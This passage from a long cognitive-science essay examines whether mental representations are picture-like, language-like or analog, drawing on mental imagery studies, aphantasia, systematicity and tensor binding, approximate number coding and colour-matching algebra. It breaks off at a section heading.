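The tacit knowledge explanation also has problems. None of the students in the island experiment said they had suspected its purpose. Pylyshyn can reply that they needed to know only what seeing is like, not what the experimenters hoped to find, but knowledge that people can't report is hard to rule out. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that the rates at which people scanned visible displays correlated strongly with the rates at which they scanned imagined ones. To produce this correlation from tacit knowledge, people would have to know something about how fast they scan, as well as that longer distances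 take longer. A mechanism shared by vision and imagery is a simpler explanation, although it could use either format.

Pylyshyn doesn't apply the same explanation to rotation, which he thinks beliefs probably can't alter. He objects instead that people may not turn a whole image. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during the task in 1976 and found that they looked back and forth between the two figures, checking distinctive features. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, the apparent speed of rotation depended on how complex the figure was and how hard it was to make the comparison afterwards. It is hard to see why either would matter if people simply turned a rigid picture. He suggests that limits on working memory lead people to update a few parts at a time in small steps, which they could do with a picture or a description. Funt (1983) argued that the straight line follows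 from constraints on parallel processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shepard and Metzler never told people to use imagery.

### What makes a format depictive

Kosslyn called a picture-like format *depictive* and defined it in enough detail to test. Each part of a depictive representation stands for a part of the object, and distances between parts of the representation correspond to distances between the parts they stand for. On a strict reading, the two sets of distances are proportional. On a looser one, a greater distance on the object only has to correspond to a greater distance in the representation. Kosslyn adds that a depictive representation can't specify a shape without also specifying its size and orientation, whereas a description can leave these out.

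It is hard to say what d measures. In his 1994 book, Kosslyn allowed it to be a distance in a "functional space", like an array in a computer. The cells of an array may be scattered in memory, but a program can treat some as close together and others as far apart. Pylyshyn objects, much as Anderson did about rotating a grid, that a programmer has to add a rule to make the program visit the cells in between. The programmer could just as well, he says, add a rule to a list of sentences, so that getting from "hut" to "well" means first going through every place named between them. Without a reason why the rule holds, the theory doesn't explain the scanning times. On a real surface, the rule holds because anything moving at a given speed takes longer to go further.

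Pylyshyn's conclusion that only a literal surface could explain the response times is too strong. A network in which each cell could pass signals only to a few others could also explain them, because activity would have to go through the cells in between, wherever those cells were in the brain. Researchers could look for this kind of wiring. Kosslyn, however, came to defend the literal version, arguing that the visual cortex uses space to represent space.

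### Maps in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points on its surface, so seeing a shape produces a copy of it there. The copy is heavily distorted because the centre of gaze takes up far more of the cortex than the edges do, so the map meets the looser reading of Kosslyn's definition at best. If imagining a shape produced a similar copy, that would be the kind of evidence that Anderson had said would make further doubt unreasonable.

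In 1995, Kosslyn's group used PET scans, which measure blood flow, to compare small and large mental images. Small images produced more activity towards the back of the mapped region, and large ones produced more towards the front, as with objects that people see. Under the picture theory, people notice details faster in large images because these take up more of the display. Pylyshyn replied that the active area should therefore get bigger, not just move, but the scans showed only where the activity was.

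Other studies found activity only in later visual areas. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* suggests that the early areas may take part only when a task requires fine detail. It also cites studies that used *decoders*, programs that learn to identify what a person is seeing from patterns of brain activity. Some decoders trained only on seeing can also identify what people are imagining, so the brain activity for seeing and imagining must partly overlap.

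A brain scan can't show whether the activity it detects contributes to the task. In 1999, Kosslyn and colleagues tested this with magnetic pulses, which temporarily disrupt the cortex beneath them. People compared properties of striped patterns, such as stripe length, either from memory with their eyes closed or while looking at them. They did worse in both cases after pulses to the back of the brain than after a sham treatment. This is good evidence that the region helps with imagery, but the pulses would have impaired performance whether the region held a picture or a description.

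Pylyshyn cites patients who became blind from damage to the visual cortex but kept their imagery, and others who lost imagery but could still see. Kosslyn replied that imagery and perception share only about two-thirds of the brain areas they use, so damage elsewhere can affect one and spare the other. That could explain many cases, but not easily those with damage to the primary visual cortex, where the picture should be, unless enough of that cortex survived.

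Martha Farah and colleagues described a patient whose case seems to support Kosslyn. After surgeons removed the visual area on one side of her brain, her field of view narrowed, and so did her mental images. Pylyshyn points out that she had lived with her new vision for nearly a year before the test, so she could have been simulating how things now looked to her.

Blind people also produce the usual patterns of response times. Kosslyn explained this by saying that they have spatial images, which depend on the parietal lobes, but not visual ones. In one experiment, people who had been blind from birth pointed accurately to the left and right edges of an object near them. But when they imagined it further away, they didn't bring their arms closer together, whereas sighted people do. This supports his distinction, but since blind people show the usual scanning times, those times are not evidence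 of visual images in particular. Kosslyn noted that the parietal lobes seem to contain maps too.

None of this establishes that the brain uses the layout of these maps as a format. If a surgeon could move every neuron in the primary visual cortex to a random position without changing its connections or the time its signals take, the map would be gone, but every neuron would receive the same signals as before, and the person would see and imagine as before. By Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's test, the neurons' positions would be like the type of paper a map is printed on, which is not part of the vehicle. The map in the cortex might exist simply because it keeps the connections between neurons short.

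The connections might still encode nearness, for instance if neurons that stand for neighbouring places mostly influence one another. Researchers could test whether the brain uses this encoding by changing the activity at one point on the map and checking whether an imagined object seems to shift by the corresponding amount. Similar evidence exists for seeing. When surgeons stimulate a point on the visual cortex, people see a flash at a particular place, and stimulating a nearby point moves the flash to a nearby place. But even this shows only that activity at each point stands for a place, not that the brain works out distances from the relations between the points.

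### People who report no mental pictures

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people have *aphantasia*, meaning they report little or no voluntary imagery. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire that asks people to picture things such as a rising sun and rate the vividness of 16 details from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). If people need a visual image to mentally rotate a shape, those with aphantasia should find the task very difficult.

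Response times did not show that mental images are picture-like. Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested a large group on block shapes and human figures in *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*. People with aphantasia were slower than the comparison group but made fewer mistakes. In both groups, response times and errors increased linearly with the angle of rotation. The comparison group mostly reported rotating the object, while people with aphantasia favoured analytic strategies. If these reports are accurate, the well-known linear increase in response times can occur without anyone rotating a mental picture.

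Correct answers alone are even weaker evidence of picture-like representations than response times are. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found that several language models could solve problems that researchers had thought required visual imagery.

Individual patients can be harder to classify. M.X., an architect, suddenly lost his ability to visualise. On a standard rotation task, he was as accurate as other people but almost 40 per cent slower, and his times did not form a perfectly straight line, according to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*. Yet in a later experiment with tilted letters, scalp electrodes recorded a signal that normally accompanies mental rotation, but only for normal letters, not mirror-reversed ones. He may have rotated the normal letters and dealt with the reversed ones differently, though he was highly accurate with both.

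Experiments on visual memory also give mixed evidence about how people do the task. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, reviews two experiments in which people had to remember the tilt of a striped patch. In one, people saw the patch for at least a second. Those with aphantasia remembered it as well as others, but lacked the usual advantage for vertical and horizontal stripes and were less likely to say they had tried to picture it. They may have used labels such as "two o'clock". In the other experiment, Knight and colleagues made labelling difficult by showing the patch for a quarter of a second and then covering it with another pattern. People then waited nine seconds, and on half the trials they also had to memorise a sequence of dots. Even people with the lowest possible score on the imagery questionnaire showed no significant disadvantage.

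Brain scans from a similar task suggest that people with aphantasia keep visual information. A decoder could identify the remembered tilt from early visual areas equally well in people with and without aphantasia, and it was more accurate for people who remembered the tilt better. This makes a purely verbal strategy unlikely in that task.

Other tests do find differences between people with aphantasia and other people, which suggests that those with aphantasia don't just describe ordinary images differently. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright, but the pupils of people with aphantasia don't. Experimenters can also show a green pattern to one eye and a red one to the other, so that people see the two alternately. Most people tend to see first whichever pattern they have just imagined, a tendency not found in people with aphantasia.

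Phillips, who has aphantasia himself, thinks that many people with the condition lack *visual-object imagery*, such as colours and faces, but keep *spatial imagery*, which represents where things are and how they move. He argues in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* that the pupil and colour tests require visual-object imagery, while rotation can rely on spatial imagery. Brain damage can impair one kind and spare the other. A 1985 report described one patient who could no longer imagine colours, faces or animals properly but had excellent spatial imagery, and another with roughly the opposite pattern.

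Response times fit this account too. In *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, people judged from memory which of two animals is longer and answered questions about faces and places. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower at everything except the spatial questions. *Similar eye movements in aphantasia and visualizers during mental map exploration* (2026) reports that people with aphantasia also move their eyes much as others do when they explore a map in their minds. But Phillips's distinction is mainly about content rather than format. Someone could store the positions of Paris and Bordeaux in a map-like code or as a pair of coordinates, and equal accuracy would fit either.

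The same problem affects the most direct brain evidence. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with and without aphantasia tried to imagine specific patterns, and a decoder could identify the patterns from early visual cortex in both groups. In people with aphantasia, however, the activity was spread across both sides of the brain, and decoders trained on activity from seeing the patterns did not work on activity from imagining them. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that researchers should not call the activity unconscious imagery unless it resembles activity during perception.

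Their objection is reasonable if "imagery" means a code shared with seeing, but it doesn't settle the format. Decoding may fail even when both codes are picture-like, just as a program trained on maps with north at the top may fail on maps with north at the bottom. Successful decoding doesn't show that a code is picture-like either, since a program could also learn to read the tilt of a stripe from a number.

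## What do systematic thinking and approximate counting show about their codes?

Two other arguments rely on patterns in what people can and can't do, rather than on how long they take to do a task, as in the imagery debate. People who can think one thought can usually think related ones, which suggests a code with reusable parts. People can also tell 20 dots from 40 as easily as 10 from 20, which suggests a code in which some magnitude in the brain varies with the number. A system with a different format could mimic either pattern, so both arguments depend on how much each side has to assume to explain the pattern.

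### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property *systematicity* and used it to argue for a language-like code. Their argument has four premises:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others that rearrange the same ideas.
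2. This is a regular feature of minds, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. If the thought has separate parts for John, loving and Mary, a mind that can combine them in one order can combine them in the other.
4. If each thought is a single unit without parts, a mind could have the unit for one thought and lack the unit for the other.

They concluded that thoughts have reusable parts. They were arguing against *connectionism*, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. They pointed out that an arrow from one unit to another in a connectionist diagram can mean only that the first affects the second, not that one is part of the other.

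Representations with parts also help to explain inference. "Mary went to the store" follows from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" and is part of it, so a mechanism that detaches whatever comes after "and" will make the right inference for any pair of sentences joined by "and". A network with one unit for the whole sentence and another for its second half has to learn the link between them, typically from their occurring together in training.

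Fodor and Pylyshyn also used an older argument, that a finite mind can produce unlimited thoughts only by recombining parts. Critics could object that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts. The argument from systematicity avoids this objection because two thoughts are enough to state it.

Its third premise also requires the assumption that the code's rules treat all names alike. Without that assumption, a code could have reusable parts but also a rule that allows "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. A mind with that code could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued on grounds like these that reusable parts don't explain systematicity by themselves.

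### Binding John to the role of lover

A network with one unit each for John, Mary and loving activates the same three units for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it needs some way to record who has which role. Smolensky (1990) gave a general method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Each role is a list of numbers, and so is each *filler*, the person or thing in the role. The network binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid of products. It represents the whole thought by adding the grids for all the pairs, entry by entry.

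For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Binding John to the role of lover gives four units the values 1×1, 1×1, 2×1 and 2×1, which are 1, 1, 2 and 2.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved one | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** (sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
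| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved one | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** (sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the network can recover the fillers. To find the lover in the first thought, it multiplies each pair of units by the role (1, 1), adds the products and halves the sum. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), which is John. The recovery is exact because the two roles are at right angles. Roles that overlap would need a different readout or would interfere with one another.

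The same multiplication binds any filler to any role, so a network that can form a thought with John in one role and Mary in another can also form the thought with their roles swapped. But every unit in the sum mixes a contribution from John with one from Mary, so no unit stands for John.

This raised the question of whether Smolensky had replaced symbols or only shown how to build them from units. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionists. Their networks must explain systematicity to provide an adequate theory of the mind, but if they do so by implementing a language of thought, they don't provide an alternative to one.

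In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that his networks didn't explain why thought is systematic. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can affect whoever reads it. Smolensky's networks represent the sentence as a sum of patterns, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the pattern for John isn't present in that sum, so it can't cause anything. Chater and Oaksford pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models that were supposed to explain systematicity, including Smolensky's, and found it generally unclear whether they did.

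Whether the network implements symbols depends partly on what it does next. If it always recovers John and Mary before doing anything else, it is reasonable to say that it does. But it can also operate on the whole pattern without recovering either name. Reversing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns the pattern for "John loves Mary" directly into the pattern for "Mary loves John", and the same operation works for any two fillers. This process is sensitive to the structure of the thought, although it doesn't handle separate symbols as a sentence-based process would. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that connectionist processes could not be sensitive to structure.

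### A network that learned to be systematic

Smolensky designed his code by hand. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether an ordinary network could learn to be systematic without built-in symbols. They gave 25 people instructions in an invented language and asked them to respond with rows of coloured circles. For example, "lug" might mean one blue circle and "lug fep" three. Someone who then learned that "zup" meant a yellow circle should respond to "zup fep" with three yellow circles. Other words reversed the order of their neighbours or made them alternate, and the hardest instructions combined several such words.

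The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. It trained on 100,000 small tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated meanings and rules. It therefore couldn't succeed by memorising what "dax" meant, and had to work out the meanings from the examples in each task. On the same test, people answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. The resemblance is partly due to Lake and Baroni including human-like mistakes in the training. A version trained only on correct answers got everything right.

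This result counts against the claim that a system must have built-in symbols to behave systematically. It is weaker evidence of what kind of code the network learned. Lake and Baroni generated the training tasks from symbolic rules, and the network may have learned a code that works like those rules. The network also failed on other tests that required longer outputs than any in its training. In a 2025 position paper, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that such networks succeed only under a narrow training set-up. If so, Lake and Baroni explained how training can make a network systematic, but not why human minds are systematic without such a training programme.

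### The wider case for a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum rest their modern case for a language of thought on more than systematicity. They list six properties, including logical operators, and argue that a language-like code would explain why these tend to occur together. They look for the properties in cases where spoken language is unlikely to be responsible, including how vision tracks objects, adults' automatic inferences, and the reasoning of infants and animals.

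One example is a task with four cups. An experimenter hides one reward in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D, then shows that A is empty. The best choice is now B, which must contain a reward, while C and D each have only an even chance. Children of three and over tend to choose B, and so did a grey parrot called Griffin. They seem to reason, "A or B; not A; therefore B." If so, the parrot's code includes something like "or" and "not".

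A code without logical symbols could produce the same choice. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argued in 2009 that an animal could solve such problems by attaching probabilities to places on a mental map. Each of the four cups would start at 0.5. If A turned out to be empty, its probability would drop to 0 and B's would rise to 1, while C and D would stay at 0.5. The animal would then go to the cup with the highest probability. In a commentary on the paper by Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, Susan Carey, who helped develop the four-cup task, also questioned whether creatures without language have mental symbols for logical connectives.

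Quilty-Dunn and colleagues can answer that a map explains the cup results but not the rest of their evidence, so their critics need a new explanation for each finding. This is an advantage for their view, but the evidence for different properties often comes from different species and tasks. Because they claim that the six properties belong together, their evidence would be stronger if researchers found most of them in a single system.

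### Telling 20 dots from 40

People can judge roughly how many dots are on a screen without counting them. How well they compare two groups depends on the ratio between the numbers, not the difference. In *Beyond the icon*, Clarke (2020) gives the example of someone who can just tell 7 from 8. That person will do equally well with 35 and 40, but worse with 8 and 9. This dependence on ratio is *Weber's law*, which also holds, at least roughly, for length, duration, brightness, loudness and weight. It doesn't apply to groups of up to about three, which people recognise accurately at a glance.

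Six-month-old infants can tell two groups apart by number only if one has at least twice as many items as the other. Animals show this ratio effect too, and not only with things they see. Clarke describes a 1984 experiment in which rats learned to respond to a particular number of tones and then immediately responded in the same way to the same number of flashes. Psychologists attribute such judgements to an *approximate number system*.

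Beck (2023) argues in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception* that the system for approximate counting uses an analog code. Suppose that a group of neurons fires faster when there are more dots, and that the rate is noisy. Forty dots usually produce 40 impulses per second, but sometimes 39 or 41, and less often 38 or 42. The rates for 40 and 39 dots overlap almost completely, so people will confuse those two numbers, while the rates for 40 and 20 dots hardly overlap.

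If the brain used binary digits and noise flipped some of them at random, people should confuse 40 with 32 more often than with 39, but they don't. Forty is 101000 in binary. Flipping one digit can turn it into 100000, which is 32, but turning it into 100111, which is 39, takes four flips. In the analog code, similar numbers have similar vehicles, so small disturbances produce small errors, which is often not true of the binary code.

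This explains why people confuse neighbouring numbers, but Weber's law also depends on how the noise changes with the number, as Beck acknowledges in a footnote. Dehaene (2007) treats the internal scale and the amount of noise as separate choices, which Weber's law constrains. The table shows why. In each row, the noise is bell-shaped and set so that people compare 10 with 20 correctly 90 per cent of the time.

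| Internal scale and noise | 10 against 20 | 20 against 40 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number, with the same noise throughout | 90% | 99.5% |
| In proportion, with noise that grows with the square root of the number | 90% | 96.5% |
| In proportion, with noise that grows in proportion too | 90% | 90% |
| Logarithmic, with the same noise throughout | 90% | 90% |

Only the last two rows follow Weber's law. The logarithmic scale follows it because doubling a number always moves it the same distance along the scale.

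Clarke illustrates the analog code with a system that represents each item by a piece of line between 2 and 3 cm long. Three items then make a line of 6 to 9 cm and four make one of 8 to 12 cm, so a line of 8.5 cm could mean either. These ranges grow in proportion to the number of items. But if each piece varies independently, long pieces tend to cancel out short ones, and the typical error grows only with the square root of the number. Weber's law requires the typical error to grow in proportion to the number, so the pieces in a line would have to vary together, as if someone had drawn them all with the same stretched ruler.

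Weber's law may hold less exactly than the argument suggests. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) reanalysed two studies that others had cited as prime examples of the law. In both, people's estimates became more variable as the numbers grew, but by less than the law predicts. The exact form of the law is therefore weaker evidence about the mechanism, though this finding doesn't support a binary code with random bit flips either.

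### A digital code with the same limits

Some digital codes naturally produce a ratio effect. The psychologist Randy Gallistel proposes in *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* (2021) that brains store a number in two parts, a significand that gives the leading digits and an exponent that gives the scale. Scientific notation has the same two parts, as in 4 × 10³ for 4,000.

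Suppose a system keeps only the first three binary digits of a number and records how many times to double the value they represent. Ten is 1010, so the system stores 101, which is 5, and one doubling. Eleven is 1011, so the system stores the same digits and the same doubling.

| Numbers | Digits kept | Doublings | Value stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 101 | 1 | 10 |
| 12–13 | 110 | 1 | 12 |
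| 20–23 | 101 | 2 | 20 |
| 24–27 | 110 | 2 | 24 |
| 40–47 | 101 | 3 | 40 |
| 48–55 | 110 | 3 | 48 |

This system can't tell 10 from 11, 20 from 22 or 40 from 44, but it can tell 10 from 12, 20 from 24 and 40 from 48. People's performance declines more gradually, so the code also needs noise to match it. If the stored significand is sometimes too high or too low by one, the error is 2 for the number 10, 4 for 20 and 8 for 40. The error doubles when the number doubles, so 20 and 40 are exactly as easy to confuse as 10 and 20.

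Beck accepts that a digital code could produce Weber's law if its noise were tailored to fit, but objects that this would be ad hoc. His objection still partly applies here. The exponent (the number of doublings) for 20 is 2, or 10 in binary, and flipping its last digit makes it 3, which turns 20 into 40. To avoid such errors, the noise has to affect the significand but not the exponent, and the theory should explain why it does. But there is a reason to keep a fixed number of digits that has nothing to do with Weber's law. Computers routinely store numbers this way because it covers a wide range in little space. Since an analog code also needs the right kind of noise, its advantage over this digital code is smaller than its advantage over plain binary.

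The two could also differ in detail. The three-digit code stores 15 as 14 and 16 as 16, so without noise it distinguishes them. It doesn't distinguish 10 from 11, even though they differ by a larger ratio. An experimenter could look for such irregularities, but more digits or more noise would make them hard to detect.

People are slower and make more mistakes when they compare written digits that are close together, such as 7 and 8, or pairs of larger digits. Many researchers took this as a sign that people convert digits into analog magnitudes. *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2018) describes an alternative in which each digit is a separate node in a network, like a word in a mental dictionary. In this model, nodes for nearby numbers have stronger links, which makes them harder to tell apart, and people process small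 numbers more easily because they encounter them more often. The two models' predicted response times correlate at 0.89, so data that fit one model well also fit the other fairly well.

Krajcsi and colleagues therefore examined performance on every pair of numbers instead of relying on overall fit. Twenty students each compared digits from 1 to 9 and groups of 5 to 45 dots in the same ratios, with 720 trials of each. The analog model described performance on the dots fairly well, but its predictions for the digits were poorer and systematically wrong. This supports an analog code for dots and a different one for written digits, even though both tasks appear to show the same effect.

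Recordings from monkeys' brains suggest that the brain may encode the number of dots in more than one way. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found neurons whose activity was graded by the number of items, from 2 to 32. This is close to the code that Beck imagines. Clarke cites other neurons that each respond most to a particular number. A neuron tuned to five fires most reliably for five items, and sometimes for four or six. In this second code, which neurons fire matters as well as how fast they fire. Roitman and colleagues suggest that the graded neurons may provide input to the tuned ones. Both kinds of neuron can lead an animal to confuse neighbouring numbers, so behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference.

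An analog code need not be picture-like. Clarke imagines someone who counts coconuts by removing a cupful of water from a full barrel for each one. The water level falls as the number of coconuts rises, and because cupfuls vary, the error grows with the count. But a part of the remaining water doesn't stand for a part of the coconuts, the way a part of a picture stands for a part of what it shows.

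### What each argument rules out

Beck compares his argument with the one from systematicity. He notes that a thinker could be systematic by coincidence, with a separate unstructured state for every thought, and that systematicity could also emerge from a vast neural network. Each argument supports the format that needs fewer special assumptions to explain the pattern, but neither is a proof.

How strongly a behavior supports one code depends on the alternative being considered. Systematicity is good evidence against a mind that stores each thought as an unrelated unit, because that design gives no reason to expect that a mind capable of one thought could also think related ones. It is much weaker evidence against Smolensky's code, in which one general operation binds any filler to any role. Likewise, Weber's law is good evidence against a code that stores numbers as plain binary digits with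 random errors, but not against one that uses a significand and exponent.

The two arguments can also both be right, about different systems or even the same one. Clarke and Beck, in *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, hold that approximate number representations have a different format from conceptual thoughts, and that the mind needs extra computation to translate between them. Clarke has also argued that analog representations, including those of the approximate number system, have constituent parts. On that view, a code with reusable parts can still be analog, so Weber's law doesn't show that a code lacks parts.

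## What did colour matching reveal about the eye, and what did it leave open?

In the nineteenth century, scientists concluded from the way people match colours that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Physiologists confirmed this more than a century later by measuring the receptors directly. But colour matches alone could not show how strongly each receptor responds to each wavelength, or what the brain does with the signals, and simple algebra shows why.

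### Three lights can match any other

In a colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a small disc split in half. A test light fills one half. In the other, the person adjusts a mixture of three lights, called *primaries*, until both halves look the same. Brainard and Stockman's *Colorimetry* gives an example with red, green and blue primaries at wavelengths of 645, 526 and 444 nanometres (nm). Visible light runs from about 400 to 700 nm.

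People with normal colour vision can match any test light in this way, as long as no two of the primaries can be mixed to match the third. For most single-wavelength lights, though, the person has to move one primary to the test side so that, for example, the test light plus red matches green plus blue. Researchers then record a negative amount of red.

Thomas Young proposed in 1802 that the eye has three kinds of receptor. James Clerk Maxwell made the first careful measurements of colour matches in the 1850s, and Hermann von Helmholtz developed Young's idea into a theory. Colour matching requires three primaries and no more, as one would expect if the eye reduced every light to three signals.

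Matches also survive changes that alter how the colours look. *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* (Smith and Pokorny, 2003) reports that two matching lights still match after the experimenter adds a coloured surround, even if both now look different. This suggests that the two lights produce the same signals in the receptors, since later stages could not distinguish the lights from identical signals.

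However, the number of primaries doesn't always equal the number of receptor types. If the test disc is large or away from the centre of gaze, the rods, which people use for night vision, respond as well. Four kinds of receptor are then active, but people still need only three primaries. Smith and Pokorny conclude that the nervous system sets the limit here. Matching reveals the smallest number of independent signals at any stage between the light and the response. For a small disc at the centre of gaze, the stage with the fewest signals is the receptors.

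### How different lights produce the same signals

The receptors for daytime vision are called *cones*. A cone is more likely to absorb light at some wavelengths than at others, but once it has absorbed a photon, the effect is the same whatever the wavelength. A single cone can therefore respond identically to a dim light that it absorbs well and a bright light that it absorbs badly. The brain can get information about wavelength only by comparing the responses of different kinds of cone.

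A light can be written as a list of its intensities at each wavelength, s. The sensitivities of the three kinds of cone form a table with three rows, L. Multiplying each intensity by a cone's sensitivity at that wavelength and adding the results gives the cone's response, so Ls is a list of three responses. Two lights s and t match when

Ls = Lt

A simplified example divides the spectrum into four bands, from short wavelengths to long ones.

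| Receptor | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one light has one unit of intensity in each of bands 1 and 3, and another has one unit in each of bands 2 and 4. The lights have no wavelengths in common, but both produce a response of 1 in the short receptor, 2 in the middle and 1 in the long, so they look identical. Researchers call such pairs *metamers*.

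The same pair shows why a primary may have to change sides. If the primaries are bands 1, 3 and 4, no mixture of them can match band 2 alone. Band 2 stimulates the middle receptor but not the long one, while bands 3 and 4 stimulate both and band 1 stimulates neither. The person can make a match only by adding band 4 to the test light, which gives bands 2 and 4 on one side and bands 1 and 3 on the other.

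### Different receptors, same matches

A second eye could have the same short and long receptors but a narrower middle receptor, with sensitivities of 0, 1, 1 and 0. For any light, the narrow receptor's response equals the original middle receptor's response minus the long receptor's. Anyone who knows the three responses of either eye can therefore calculate those of the other. If two lights produce the same responses in one eye, they also do so in the other, so exactly the same lights match for both eyes.

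The general rule is that L can be replaced by AL, where A is any table of three rows and three columns whose effect can be reversed. If Ls = Lt, then multiplying both sides by A gives ALs = ALt. Multiplying by the inverse of A leads back to Ls = Lt. Wandell (2015) presents this result as a uniqueness theorem. Matching determines the receptors' sensitivities up to a reversible linear change, and so it fixes the number of dimensions but not the individual curves. (A similar theorem applies to the outputs of some neural networks.)

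The change A plays the same role as the translation between formats in Anderson's proof, but it is much more restricted. Anderson allowed any reversible translation, whereas here the alternatives must be weighted sums of the same three curves, because scientists know that cones add up the photons they absorb. Only the nine entries of A remain unknown. Some choices of A would give a receptor negative sensitivity to some wavelengths, which is physically impossible, but the example shows that more than one answer remains after ruling these out.

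### What colour-blind people and single cones added

Some colour-blind people, called *dichromats*, need only two primaries to match any light. In the 1880s, the physicist Arthur König made the further assumption that they lack one kind of receptor and that their other two are normal.

Suppose someone with one of the simplified eyes lacks the long receptor. If their middle receptor is the broad one, one unit of band 3 looks the same as two units of band 4, because both give a middle response of 2 and a short response of 0. If it is the narrow one, they can't see band 4 at all, so it can't match band 3 at any intensity. Asking a colour-blind person whether the two bands can be made to match would therefore distinguish the two designs, which normal observers' matches can't do.

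Researchers used the same idea to find the real curves. Brainard and Stockman explain that short-wavelength cones do not respond to a red primary, which leaves eight of the nine unknown numbers, or five if only the shape of each curve matters and not its overall height. Researchers can estimate these five by comparing dichromats' colour matches with other people's, or by measuring how sensitive dichromats are to each wavelength. König assumed that dichromats are missing a receptor, but a dichromat might have had an abnormal one instead. Researchers can now use genetic tests to choose only dichromats who fit the assumption.

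In the 1980s, Julie Schnapf, Denis Baylor and colleagues measured the electrical current from single cones as they responded to light. Wandell reports that these measurements quantitatively predict the results of colour-matching experiments. According to the course notes of NYU's *Mathematical Tools for Neural and Cognitive Science* (2025), the discovery that human trichromacy comes from three cone types was made in the late 1980s, nearly two centuries after Young's proposal.

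None of this determines what colours look like. The same light from a patch can look brown against a bright background and orange against a dark one. The textbook chapter *Color* explains that matches depend on what the cones absorb at a single point, while appearance also depends on the pattern across the rest of the retina. Mausfeld argues in *Colour within an internalist framework* that three dimensions are too few to describe how colours look, even for a patch on a plain background.

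### Cancelling red with green

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Ewald Hering noticed that a colour can look reddish yellow or reddish blue, but no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. He proposed that the visual system has opposed processes for red and green, yellow and blue, and black and white. His theory gives a special role to the four *unique hues*, such as a yellow that looks neither reddish nor greenish.

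Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson tried to measure these processes in the 1950s, using themselves as observers. They looked at a light of a single wavelength, such as an orange one, and added green light until the mixture no longer looked reddish. They used the amount of green to measure how reddish the orange had been. They then measured its yellowness by adding blue. Repeating this *hue cancellation* across the spectrum gave one curve for red and green and another for yellow and blue. Many researchers took these curves to be the sensitivities of two channels in the brain that combine signals from the cones. *From pictures to reality* still describes the experiment as validating Hering's model.

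Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, tested whether the curves require such channels. They used a network whose output is identical to its input. The input was cone responses in one version, the red, green and blue values of a digital image in another, and an opponent code in a third. A program adjusted four cancelling lights until each test colour came as close as possible to grey. All three versions produced curves much like the human ones. With very different cancelling lights, the curves looked less human in all three versions.

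The algebra of colour matching explains why the code made so little difference. Turning a colour grey means matching it with a grey light, and reversible changes to the signals after the receptors do not affect which lights match.

Hurvich and Jameson did not have a grey light to match, however. They judged when the redness had gone. Vila-Tomás and colleagues don't consider this a fundamental difference, but it does add some information, because matches alone can't show which lights people see as neither reddish nor greenish. Suppose that a person's judgement depends on a redness score, which is a weighted sum of the three cone responses. If an orange light scores 6 and each unit of green scores −2, three units of green will cancel the redness. The brain could calculate this score early and send it along a dedicated channel. Or it could keep the three cone signals separate and calculate the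 score only when it has to make a judgement, like the threshold device. The cancellation curve would be the same. (Real judgements follow such a sum only approximately.)

### Opponent cells with different axes

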